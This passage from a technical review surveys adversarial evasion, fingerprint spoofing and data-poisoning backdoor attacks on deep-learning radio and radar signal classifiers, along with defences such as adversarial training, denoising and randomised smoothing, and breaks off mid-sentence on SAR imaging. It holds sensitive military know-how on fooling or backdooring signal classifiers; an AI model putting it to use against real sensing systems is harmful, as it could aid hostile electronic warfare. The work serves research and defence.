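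The measured advantage is smaller. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) used the one-step attack on a similar network trained on the same public data. At a PSR of −10 dB, the network did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time with 11 labels. Random noise needed 8 dB more power for the same effect. Three factors would reduce the attack's advantage over noise. The network is not linear, the one-step attack does not make the best use of its power, and strong noise also destroys information that the classifier needs.

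An 8 dB advantage means an attacker needs about a sixth of a noise jammer's power. This is useful, but an operator could achieve the same effect with a more powerful noise jammer, without knowing anything about the network. A perturbation's greater advantage is that it may go unnoticed, whereas noise nearly as strong as the signal would be noticed.

The same study supports the idea that a network with more inputs is easier to attack. Flowers and colleagues trained three versions of the network, which read 128, 256 and 512 I/Q pairs at a time. Accuracy increased with input length when there was almost no interference, but decreased with input length once the perturbation exceeded a PSR of −15 dB.

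### One perturbation for every signal

The 2018 search gives the attacker three advantages that an opponent would rarely have. It uses the network's weights, it lines up each number in the perturbation with its counterpart in the signal, and it starts from the exact signal that the receiver measured, including noise that no distant transmitter can know in advance.

Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes the classifier to mislabel most signals it is added to. For each signal in a sample, they calculated the direction that raises the loss fastest, then stacked these directions as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's first principal component is roughly the direction the rows have most in common. They scaled this component to the permitted power to get the universal perturbation. The calculation took 0.3 seconds for 50 signals, compared with 20 to 30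 seconds for an earlier method.

At a PSR of −10 dB, this one pattern cut the classifier's accuracy by about half. Random noise of equal power did far less damage. An attacker who doesn't know the signal is still less effective than one who does, since at an SNR of 10 dB a perturbation of the same strength tailored to the signal fools the classifier every time.

They then removed the other two advantages. They computed the pattern on a substitute network with a quite different design and shifted it by a random amount before adding it to the signals, as if the attacker did not know when each signal began. The pattern worked nearly as well as before. But as Flowers and colleagues point out, the attacker still had an important advantage because the substitute had been trained on the victim's own training data. An opponent would have to collect its own.

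### What survives transmission

All these perturbations went straight into the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues call this direct access and distinguish it from two attacks that an opponent could carry out by radio. In "self protect", the sender adds the perturbation to its own signal, as in the example of the jammer that searches for BPSK signals. In "cover", a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, perhaps on behalf of several small radios that cannot spare the power.

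They tested the self-protecting sender in simulation, giving it full knowledge of the eavesdropper's network. The sender now has to worry about the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that its own receiver gets wrong, because the perturbation interferes with that receiver too. It can compensate with more power:

| Modulation and perturbation | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost to the sender |
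|---|---|---|
| BPSK, PSR −8 dB | 20% at an SNR of 10 dB | about 2 dB more power |
| BPSK, PSR −4 dB | about 0% | about 4 dB more power |
| QPSK | below 20% | about 4 dB more power |
| QAM16, PSR −4 dB | no clear gain over sending normally | 16% of bits wrong even without noise |

An increase of 4 dB means two and a half times the power, and a stronger transmission is also easier to detect and locate. QAM16 is affected most because its 16 combinations lie close together, so a modest disturbance turns one into another. At high power, the attack would often impair the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

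Noise in the eavesdropper's receiver can undo the attack. In one BPSK example, the network misread the perturbed signal, but when the researchers added noise with half the perturbation's power, it was right again on average. A QPSK example stayed misclassified, and the individual 8PSK and QAM16 examples showed no such sensitivity to noise. In the 2018 result, a perturbation no stronger than the noise always succeeded, but that attacker computed the perturbation after the noise had been added. Here the noise came afterwards and pushed some signals back across the boundary between labels.

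Small errors in tuning and timing also helped the eavesdropper. An error of just 0.1% of the sampling rate in its frequency estimate raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%. Reading the signal four samples late, or half a symbol, raised accuracy by 20% at a PSR of −12 dB. Such errors are almost inevitable when a receiver has to find an unknown signal.

The attack therefore works best against an eavesdropper with a clean recording, such as one close to the transmitter. Flowers and colleagues suggest that older methods, such as transmitting at lower power or steering the beam away, may work better against a distant eavesdropper.

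A separate transmitter has no message to protect, but its perturbation reaches the receiver by a different path from the signal. Reflections from walls, hills and vehicles combine to change the perturbation's strength and phase. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated such a path in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, but transmitted nothing over the air. In their simulation, the 2018 attack did little better than no attack when the perturbation was weak.

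If we again treat the classifier as linear for small changes, a perturbation that arrives with its phase shifted by an angle φ has cos φ times its intended effect. At 60 degrees half the effect is left, and at 90 degrees there is none. At 180 degrees the perturbation pushes the classifier towards the correct label. Phase shifts hardly affect a self-protecting transmission, because the signal and perturbation travel together and shift by the same angle.

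An attacker who knows how the radio path to the receiver alters a signal can correct for it. Let the complex number h describe how the path changes the strength and phase of one sample. Dividing the perturbation by h restores its shape, but puts most of the power into the samples that the path weakens most. Kim and colleagues had better results when they multiplied by the complex conjugate of h instead. The receiver then gets |h|² times the intended perturbation, so the phase is right and more power goes to the samples that the path weakens least.

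In their simulations, knowing the exact path from the attacker to the receiver helped an attack more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation that they computed from 40 previously collected signals and the exact path caused more errors than attacks based only on how such paths vary in general. A military attacker would have difficulty measuring the exact path, because radios normally measure it from each other's transmissions and a receiver that only listens transmits nothing. The attacker would have to use a statistical description of the path instead, which still caused errors in the simulations, but fewer.

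Wong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that attacks borrowed from image recognition were "of limited concern" to deployed radio systems, because the channel forces the attacker to use so much power that its own communication suffers. This power problem applies to a sender hiding its own signal, whereas a separate transmitter is hindered more by not knowing the signal path. The group also expected attackers to overcome such limits by building more knowledge of radio into their methods, and later work has gone in that direction.

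### Recorded signals and real radios

Much of the later work concerns a related task, radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters. Two radios of the same model differ slightly in their oscillators, amplifiers and other parts, and a network can learn the marks these differences leave on the signal. An intelligence service could use these marks to track a particular radio or radar from place to place.

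Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, used real recordings instead of simulated signals. In an office, they placed a receiver two metres from small commercial LoRa radios, a low-power type made for sensors and similar devices. One of their networks identified ten such radios with 97.6% accuracy. A tailored perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power (a PSR of −30 dB) reduced its accuracy to 5.2%.

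Impersonating a specific radio, as an attacker would to pass as a friend, took more power than avoiding recognition. At −30 dB, the network attributed only 21.3% of packets to the radio the attacker had chosen. The figure rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation had almost a third of the signal's power.

In the most demanding test, the attacker trained a substitute network on ten radios of its own, then used a universal perturbation against a network of a different design that identified ten other radios. The attacker also had to detect each packet before responding, so the perturbation missed the first two of the eight repeated sections in the preamble. With less than 2% of the signal's power, the attack still caused the network to misidentify about 81% of packets, and it stayed about as effective over three days of recordings.

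Universal perturbations tend to push every input towards the same label, so packets that really come from the radio with that label are still classified correctly. With ten radios, the attack's success rate therefore levels off at 90%.

Timing mattered more here than in the 2018 experiment. A perturbation that started after the attacker had synchronised with the packet worked better than one transmitted continuously without synchronisation. The preamble may explain the difference, because it is identical in every packet and always reaches the network in the same position. A timing shift would then weaken a perturbation fitted to the preamble more than one spread over arbitrary data.

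The experiment used real signals, but Ma and colleagues added the perturbation by computer to the spectrogram, the picture of frequency over time that the network reads. They describe this as the worst case. An attacker in the field would have to transmit a signal that still produced the right change in the spectrogram after the receiver processed it. Cheap radios are also not typical of military ones. High-quality transmitters have fewer imperfections, and Wong and colleagues note that military radios are often harder to fingerprint.

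*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used a laboratory testbed of six software-defined radios. Four acted as legitimate transmitters, one as the receiver and one as an attacker about two metres from the receiver. None had a direct line of sight to another, and transmitters and receivers were up to 18 metres apart. Such a testbed includes real reflections and hardware faults, but an opponent's transmitter would usually be kilometres away, with a signal path that changes as vehicles move.

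Fingerprinting also offers a way around the sender's dilemma. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025), the sender perturbs only the preamble of a Wi-Fi packet, because the eavesdropper takes the fingerprint from there. The data portion is unchanged, so the perturbation does not directly corrupt the message. This method does not work against a modulation classifier that uses the data portion.

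### Poisoned recordings

A perturbation has to arrive at the right moment and with the right phase, whereas data poisoning lets the attacker do much of the work beforehand. Engineers need recordings of an enemy's radars and radios to train a classifier to recognise them, and the enemy controls what those transmitters emit. It could add an unusual feature to its peacetime signals, let other countries record them, and use the same feature in war to trigger a backdoor in classifiers trained on the recordings.

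Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested a backdoor in a network that had to tell 8PSK from QAM16. They took some of the QAM16 training signals, rotated their phase by a fixed angle θ and changed their labels to 8PSK. Each I/Q pair became

I′ = I cos θ + Q sin θ

Q′ = −I sin θ + Q cos θ

The rotation leaves I² + Q² unchanged, so it could not be detected by measuring power. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the data, including the poisoned signals, and tested it on the rest. They repeated the experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

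Poisoning 100 training signals, a tenth of the total, made the network misclassify rotated QAM16 signals as 8PSK more than 90% of the time at every noise level. Even with 400 poisoned signals, the network classified ordinary signals almost as accurately as one trained on clean data, so it would have passed an acceptance test that used only ordinary signals.

The result is less certain to hold outside the simulation because the trigger is a phase rotation, which reflections and imperfect tuning also cause. In the field, these effects could create the trigger by accident or remove it. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu randomly rotated the training signals as a defence, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when they rotated the test signals as well. This suggests that the network had relied on consistent phases, which real reception does not guarantee.

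A program used the activity that signals produced in the network's last hidden layer to separate poisoned signals from clean ones. It was over 98% accurate, even when only 80 signals were poisoned. But it had learned from examples already labeled clean or poisoned, which a defender who suspects a recording is poisoned doesn't have.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, moved the trigger into the transmitter. An amplifier distorts a signal that exceeds its limit, so they strengthened selected parts of the signal just enough to cause extra distortion. The receiver records the trigger with the signal, so nobody has to break into a database to insert it. In simulation, poisoning 5% of the signals produced a success rate of about 95% at an SNR of 8 dB, while the phase rotation needed 12% for the same result. Accuracy on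 clean signals stayed within about 2% of normal. Three detection methods failed, including one that groups signals by the network's internal activity. The distortion is hard to single out because it resembles what any overdriven amplifier produces.

The same researchers varied the design in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026). They estimated which stretch of the signal most influenced the classifier and put the trigger there. With about 4% of the samples poisoned, the attack succeeded 80.3% of the time at an SNR of 16 dB and 68.7% of the time at −16 dB, where the noise is 40 times as strong as the signal. An older attack succeeded only 22.7% of the time at −16 dB. The new attack also worked on three kinds of network, so an attacker would not need to know which kind the enemy used.

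All three experiments assume that the attacker also changes the labels, which is hard to reconcile with an opponent who controls only its own transmitters. The amplifier can put the trigger into the recording, but someone on the defender's side must still label a QAM16 signal as 8PSK. An enemy could achieve that through an agent, a compromised supplier or a deception good enough to mislead the analysts, all of which are much harder than transmitting.

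A "clean-label" attack skips this step. Suppose that a country adds a trigger to the emissions of its weather radars. Foreign analysts record the emissions and correctly label them as weather radar, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that label. In war, the country adds the trigger to a radar that guides missiles. This works only if the network relies on the trigger more than on the real differences between the two radars, which is difficult to arrange when those differences are large. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) presents an attack that Salmi and Bogucka class as clean-label. Traditional statistical checks do not detect its poisoned signals. The paper also proposes a countermeasure, the same grouping by internal activity that later failed against the amplifier trigger.

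Attackers can also exploit shared data. The 2018 experiment, the main tests by Flowers and colleagues, the simulated paths of Kim and colleagues and the phase-rotation backdoor all used the same public collection of simulated signals. This makes their results easy to compare, but also less independent than they look. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu warn that a trigger hidden in such a collection would pass into every system trained on it. Users could protect themselves by checking each signal before they trust a data set, but Wong and colleagues observe that this often takes an impractical amount of computation and time.

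## Defences for classifiers of radio signals

The most common defence is to attack a classifier while training it, so that it learns the correct label for perturbed signals as well as clean ones. This has made classifiers of radio signals much less accurate on clean signals, although it did not reduce accuracy on clean images in the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits.

### Adversarial training

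Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For N training signals, the problem is

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

J is again the loss, δᵢ is the perturbation added to the signal xᵢ, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the signal. The maximisation represents an attacker who picks the perturbation within the limit ε that causes the highest loss. The minimisation represents an engineer who picks the weights that give the lowest loss against that attacker. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

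Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with a known attack. For each training signal, the program computes a perturbation against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signal. It recomputes the perturbations on every pass through the data because the weights have changed. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps and trims the total perturbation back to the limit after each one. Seven steps require seven extra gradient calculations per update, which makes training several times slower.

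Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, tried this on a public set of simulated signals with 24 modulations. Many of the signals are very noisy, so even an undisturbed classifier makes many mistakes, and random guessing would be right 4% of the time. They trained two networks, a simple one called VT-CNN2 and a deeper one called ResNet, with perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB (a hundredth of the signal's power). They then attacked the networks at three strengths:

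| Network and training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, adversarial | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2, adversarial | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |

At −20 dB, adversarial training raised ResNet's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points under attack but lowered it by 24.7 points on clean signals. If an opponent attacks a share q of all signals, the hardened ResNet makes fewer errors overall than the original only when 14.8q exceeds 24.7(1 − q), or when q is above about 63%. For VT-CNN2 the threshold is 29%. Both thresholds are calculated with all errors weighted equally, but a commander might accept many more errors on routine traffic to avoid misidentifying one missile radar.

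Maroto and colleagues also added noise after the perturbation, as happens when the attacker transmits from a distance. The noise disrupted some of the attacks, raising the ordinary ResNet's accuracy at −20 dB from 17.7% to 25.1%. The hardened network's accuracy barely changed, at 32.8%. Hardening therefore gained less for the same loss, and q would have to exceed 76% for it to be worthwhile.

Part of the loss on clean signals has a geometric explanation. In a smaller trial with 11 modulations, the hardened network could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64, which packs 64 combinations of strength and phase into the space where QAM16 has 16. Half the gap between neighbouring QAM64 combinations is about 15% of the signal's typical amplitude. A perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power has 10% of its amplitude, so with a little noise it can shift one combination into the next. Maroto and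 colleagues suspect that such perturbations actually change the modulation, in which case the network is being trained on a label that no longer fits the signal. They suggest limiting perturbations separately for each modulation.

Training against stronger attacks did not reliably help. A ResNet trained against attacks at −15 dB scored 28.1% under attacks of that strength, slightly worse than the one trained at −20 dB, and only 31.2% on clean signals.

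Adversarial training may lead a network to use better features. Maroto and colleagues computed perturbations that should make a signal look like BPSK to an adversarially trained network and to an ordinary one. The perturbations for the adversarially trained network moved the received points towards BPSK's two valid phases, while those for the ordinary network moved them in seemingly random directions. The adversarially trained network was apparently relying on the properties that define the modulation. The researchers expect such features to hold up better on unfamiliar radio channels, but they left that test for later work.

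### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training works best against the attack used in training. In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on several attacks and found that each did relatively well against the attack it was trained on. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, adding random noise to the input worked better than adversarial training.

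Their own defence first uses a detector to check whether someone has attacked the signal. If it detects an attack, the receiver discards the samples that mislead the classifier most and uses a classifier retrained without them. Under the strongest gradient-based attacks, this raised accuracy by about 25 to 51% over an undefended network. The detector recognised about 97% of clean signals as clean, but if an opponent attacks only one signal in a thousand, it would still raise about 30 false alarms for every real attack. The method also needs signals with known labels that have undergone the same attack, which a friendly transmitter can send but an enemy radar will not.

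Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, trained a network to learn new attacks quickly, an approach called meta-learning. They combined 11 substitute networks with five attack methods to get 55 kinds of perturbation, and used 50 of them in training. For each kind, the program starts from weights θ and takes a trial step on one part of the perturbed signals:

θ′ = θ − α∇J₁(θ)

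It then measures the loss J₂ of the adapted weights θ′ on the other part, and changes the starting point to make that second loss smaller:

θ ← θ − β∇J₂(θ′)

The constants α and β set the step sizes. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which optimises the weights to work against the training attacks, meta-learning optimises them so that a few further steps will adapt them to the next attack.

The test used the remaining five kinds of perturbation and a harder set of signals, which shared seven modulations with the first set. An untrained network was wrong 85.7% of the time, which is what guessing among seven labels would give. Training on clean signals reduced the error rate to 79.6%, ordinary adversarial training to 66.0% and meta-learning to 53.6%. When the meta-trained network adapted to the new environment with ten labelled signals per modulation and many unlabelled ones, its error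 rate fell to 39.1%. The same adaptation reduced the error rate of the network with ordinary adversarial training only to 52.0%.

The "unseen" attacks used methods that the network had already encountered in training. Each method appeared in 11 of the 55 combinations and only five combinations were held back, so the training data must have included at least six combinations with each method. The labelled signals are supposed to come from pilot transmissions, which a cooperating radio sends so that the receiver knows what to expect. Someone would have to identify an enemy's signals by other means. Owfi and colleagues also do not report accuracy on clean signals, so it is unclear whether the defence reduced it.

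### Removing the perturbation

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean the signal before classification. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, used only clean signals and random noise to train a network to do this. They used the same 24 modulations as Maroto and colleagues, but only signals with an SNR of 10 dB, each with 1,024 I/Q pairs.

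In training, the program mixes a clean signal x with random noise n:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n

At t = 1 the mixture xₜ is the clean signal x, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The denoiser takes xₜ and t and outputs x̂, an estimate of the clean signal. The loss is ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)², so the same error counts for more when the input is nearly clean. The idea is that real signals occupy a small part of the space of all possible number sequences, and the denoiser learns to move any input back towards that part.

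In use, the receiver gives the denoiser the received signal with no extra noise and a fixed value of t, which represents how clean the signal is assumed to be. A low value removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. On clean signals, accuracy was 37.7% at t = 0.7, 70.0% at 0.85 and 80.4% at 0.9. Accuracy was still rising at 0.9, so the classifier probably does better than 80% with no denoiser, and the defence lowers clean accuracy by at least ten points at Liu and colleagues' setting of 0.85.

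They compared this setting with a classifier trained on PGD attacks and reported relative accuracy gains of 10.20% on clean signals, at least 20.58% under PGD, and at least 39.72% under stronger kinds of attack not included in the adversarial training. The table gives absolute accuracies, with each attack at its strongest setting. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published relative gains.

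| Attack | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.0% | about 63.5% |
| PGD (used in the adversarial training) | 37.1% | at most 30.8% |
| AutoAttack (a set of four attacks) | 37.8% | at most 26.5% |
| MIM (PGD-like, with momentum) | 22.8% | at most 21.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.3% | 32.1% |
| DeepFool | 60.1% | 30.2% |

The relative gain of 10.20% on clean signals is thus about 6.5 percentage points, and the gain under PGD is at least 6 or 7 points. Even with the denoiser, the classifier mislabels more than half of the signals attacked with PGD. Against MIM, the smallest relative gain at any attack strength was 4.09%, or no more than 1.4 points. The denoiser does far better against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Both attacks search for a perturbation just large enough to change the label, so removing a small part of it can be enough to restore the correct label.

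The denoiser was also much cheaper to train. It took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacker in these tests almost certainly did not know about the denoiser. Liu and colleagues define the attack as a search for a perturbation that fools the classifier, with no mention of the denoiser, and they never describe computing an attack through both networks.

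Their results also support this. At t = 0.7, the classifier scored 37.7% on clean signals but 39.0% on signals under the weakest PGD attack, and its accuracy also rose under the other gradient-based attacks. A competent attacker who knew the whole system would never raise its accuracy, because they could simply leave the signal unchanged. Differences between test samples might explain about one percentage point, but the pattern is what we would expect if the perturbations were aimed at the classifier and the denoiser then removed them.

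The tested attacker chose δ to raise the loss of the classifier's output f(x + δ), but the receiver applies a denoiser D first and computes f(D(x + δ)). An attacker who knows this can raise the loss of f(D(x + δ)) directly, because the denoiser is a neural network and the chain rule gives the gradient through D and f together as easily as through f alone. The attacker then finds perturbations that survive the denoising or that the denoiser turns into a misleading signal. The 37.1% under PGD therefore does not measure the worst case, and how far accuracy would fall under such an attack is unknown.

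Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* that clean signals in a common data set have most of their energy at low frequencies, while standard perturbations spread over a wider range. A filter that blocks high frequencies therefore weakens the perturbation more than the signal, though only by about 1 or 2 dB for most modulations. Combined with added noise and training on filtered signals, the filter improved accuracy under attack by an average of 18 to 19%. However, an attacker who knows the filter can confine the perturbation to frequencies the filter lets through, so that none of it is removed. This restriction may make the attack less efficient.

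Defences that hide the gradient have a similar weakness. If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over many random draws. The attacker may also find a usable gradient in a substitute model when the original has none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most heuristic defences for radio eventually fail against stronger attacks designed to defeat them.

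An opponent in the field will often have to design the attack using a substitute for the denoiser, which weakens it. Liu and colleagues' figures may therefore be closer to real performance than the results of a worst-case test. But a denoiser trained on public data is easy to imitate, and a defence that depends on keeping the denoiser secret fails once the opponent captures a receiver.

An attacker can also defeat a defence just by using more power. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) describes simulations in which a network used several antennas to decide whether a signal was present and which of 61 directions it came from. Adversarial training and a denoiser each restored part of the lost accuracy at moderate perturbation power, but both failed at higher power. A classical statistical test, which compares how well each hypothesis fits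 the correlations between antennas, stayed accurate throughout. The proposed system uses this test to check the network's output.

Such a check requires equations for the signal and the noise, which exist for an antenna array. The equivalent method for modulations is optimal when the receiver has an exact model of how the channel distorts signals, but it seldom does, and the exact calculation takes too much computing power in practice.

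### Certified robustness

A defender can avoid the cycle in which better attacks defeat each new defence by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's label. The most practical method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The receiver makes many copies of the signal, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label.

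Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The certified radius is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R leaves the winning label unchanged. The formula works because the vote changes only gradually as the signal moves. If someone shifts the signal by a distance d, Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most d/σ, and the label is safe as long as p stays above one half. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the attack, so knowing the defence does not help the attacker get round it.

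The receiver has to estimate p from the votes. The procedure in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a first batch of copies to choose the label and a second to calculate a cautious lower bound on p. If the bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and the lower bound on p is 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and R = 0.58.

For a radio signal, the square of the certified radius is a limit on the perturbation's energy at the receiver, ‖δ‖₂². If a signal of 128 I/Q pairs is scaled to an average power of 1 per pair, its total energy is 128. A certified radius of 0.58 then covers perturbations with an energy of up to 0.58² = 0.34, which is a PSR of about −26 dB. An attacker has to deliver more energy than this to the receiver, by using a stronger transmitter or moving closer.

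This guarantee requires noise much stronger than the perturbations it covers. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to all 256 numbers contributes an energy of 256 × 0.25² = 16, which is an eighth of the signal's energy and 47 times that of the strongest perturbation covered. To certify the same signal against a PSR of −20 dB, the strength in the SafeAMC training, the receiver would have to add noise with nearly half the signal's power. At −10 dB, where the 2018 attacks were most effective, it would need noise with almost five times the signal's power, and the classifier would still have to give 99% of the noisy copies the same label. Certificates are therefore realistic only against perturbations much weaker than those that have done the most damage in experiments.

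*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), which simulated attacks over radio paths, also tested smoothing as a defence. Adding slightly noisy copies of signals to the training data made the classifier more accurate at every perturbation strength tested. The classifier then labelled 20 noisy copies of each attacked signal, and each label counted as a vote. For a QAM64 signal perturbed to look like QAM16, the vote was 14 to 6 for QAM64, which was too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another case, the attacker aimed for 8PSK, but the classifier labelled all 20 copies correctly.

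Even if the classifier gives all 20 copies the same label, the lower bound on p at 95% confidence is only 0.86, which gives a radius of about 1.1σ. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which allows a radius of up to 3.2σ. Running the classifier 10,000 times may be acceptable for one important signal, but hardly for a receiver that sorts millions of pulses.

The defence applies a low-pass filter after the added noise. The proof still holds because it treats the filter as part of the classifier. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and certified radius than with adversarial training. The best noise setting was 0.001, described in the text as a variance although the formula uses a standard deviation. The certified attack energy is 1,000 times larger if 0.001 is the variance than if it is the standard deviation.

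A certificate guarantees only that the label would have been the same without the perturbation. If the classifier mislabels the clean signal, smoothing can certify the wrong label. Smoothing also doesn't help with a signal whose true class is not among those the classifier can assign.

### Signals missing from the library

An ordinary classifier divides all its confidence among the labels it was trained on, so it must give a new radar one of those labels. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) describe this as forcing a false classification in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, and propose screening out unfamiliar signals before classifying the rest. An opponent can exploit the forced label without computing a perturbation, by keeping a waveform in reserve until a war.

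*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines open-set recognition as labelling signals from known classes correctly and assigning all other signals to "unknown". Rejecting low-confidence answers is not enough, because networks often assign high confidence to signals unlike any in their training data.

Julie Liu's group at Sweden's KTH uses distance instead. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, convert each drone's radio signal into a vector z of learned features. For each known class k, they calculate the average vector μₖ and the covariance matrix Σₖ, which describes how the class varies in each direction. The distance from a new signal to the class is

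dₖ(z) = √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

The system measures how far a signal is from each class, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the class varies a lot. It finds the nearest class and rejects the signal if its distance from that class is more than three standard deviations above the class's average distance. The system was trained on 18 types of drone and tested with six more. The paper reports that it successfully rejected the unfamiliar types, but gives no rejection rate.

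*IriSig-Spoof* (2026) reports how often a classifier rejected real spoofing transmissions. A network learned to recognise satellites from four days of their signals. The testers then gave it signals from the same satellites on a fifth day and spoofing signals sent outdoors by a radio that was absent from the training data. The best method for rejecting unknown signals rejected 85.83% of the spoofed signals, so about one in seven passed as genuine. A different method was the most reliable at identifying the legitimate satellites, so an operator who wants to block more spoofed signals may have to accept more mistakes about legitimate ones.

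The threshold may also stop working when an air force copies it to another aircraft, because every receiver distorts signals differently. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) explains that these distortions shift the boundaries of the known classes and the confidence values used for rejection. Researchers have tested most published methods on the receiver that supplied the training data, or on very similar ones.

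A more ambitious system would name a modulation it had never seen in training. *Seeing Radio* (2026) describes a model that reads pictures of signals and answers in words. Its accuracy was 89.55% when its training covered all the modulations, and 78.90% when the researchers left 16 of them out of the training but kept them in the test. The second figure covers familiar modulations as well as new ones, so it does not show how often the model got the new ones right.

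### Updating the library

Once a receiver has collected enough unknown signals, it can sort them into groups and add each group to the classifier as a new class. Liu, Meer and colleagues did this with their six unfamiliar drones. On average, 92% of the signals in a group came from the same type. One type ended up in two groups, probably because it sends different signals when hovering, recording and navigating, so a careless analyst could count it as two drones.

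When the classifier was trained only on signals from the new drone types, it identified 98.7% of them correctly and 0% of the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the training changes weights that the old classes depended on. Keeping five old recordings per type, 90 in all, brought accuracy on the old types back to 100%, with 98.1% on the new ones. A military library could easily store that many recordings. However, the test used one fixed division into known and unknown drones and added the new types in a single update, whereas a real library would be updated many times.

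Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to updating a classifier quickly. Owfi and colleagues' network adapted in about half a second once it had five labelled signals per modulation. Even repeating the adversarial training in Liu and Wang's comparison would take less than 15 hours on one processor. Programmers already revise the Angry Kitten jamming pod's techniques within days. Someone still has to record the new signal, work out what sent it and check that the revised classifier still recognises everything it did before.

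Automating those steps would save time, but if a receiver learned every unfamiliar signal it picked up, an opponent could poison the library simply by transmitting, as in the example of the weather radars. The drone system is partly protected because it accepts a group of signals only if enough of them belong to the same type. But checking this requires the true labels, which the receiver does not have for unknown signals, so an analyst would have to supply them.

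## Attacks on target recognition in radar images

A signal classifier can't identify a tank with its radios switched off, but an aircraft or satellite can still find it with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which supplies its own illumination and works at night and through cloud and smoke. Because people find SAR images hard to read, armed forces have good reason to use software to read them, which makes that software worth attacking. Most published attacks use the same set of images from the 1990s, and almost none have been tried outside a computer.

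### How the image forms

A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. It can separate two objects along its line of sight if they are at least about c/(2B) apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse. With a bandwidth of 591 MHz, that distance is about 25 centimetres. Separating objects side by side is much harder. At a frequency of 9.6 GHz, a one-metre antenna has a beam about 140 metres wide at a distance of 4.5 kilometres, and the echoes from all objects at that distance within the beam arrive together.

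SAR solves this by sending pulses from many points along the aircraft's path and recording the strength and phase of each echo. The distance to a point on the ground changes as the aircraft passes, so the phase of its echo also changes, in a pattern that depends on where the point lies. A computer combines the echoes as if they had been received by a single antenna as long as the flight path. In this example, about 230 metres of flight gives a sideways resolution of about 31 centimetres.

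At such frequencies, a vehicle's echo is close to the sum of echoes from a few places called scattering centres. Most metal surfaces act like mirrors and send the pulse off in another direction. Where three plates meet at right angles, however, the wave bounces off each in turn and goes back the way it came, which produces a bright point in the image. For point-like scatterers, the echo at frequency f and viewing angle φ is

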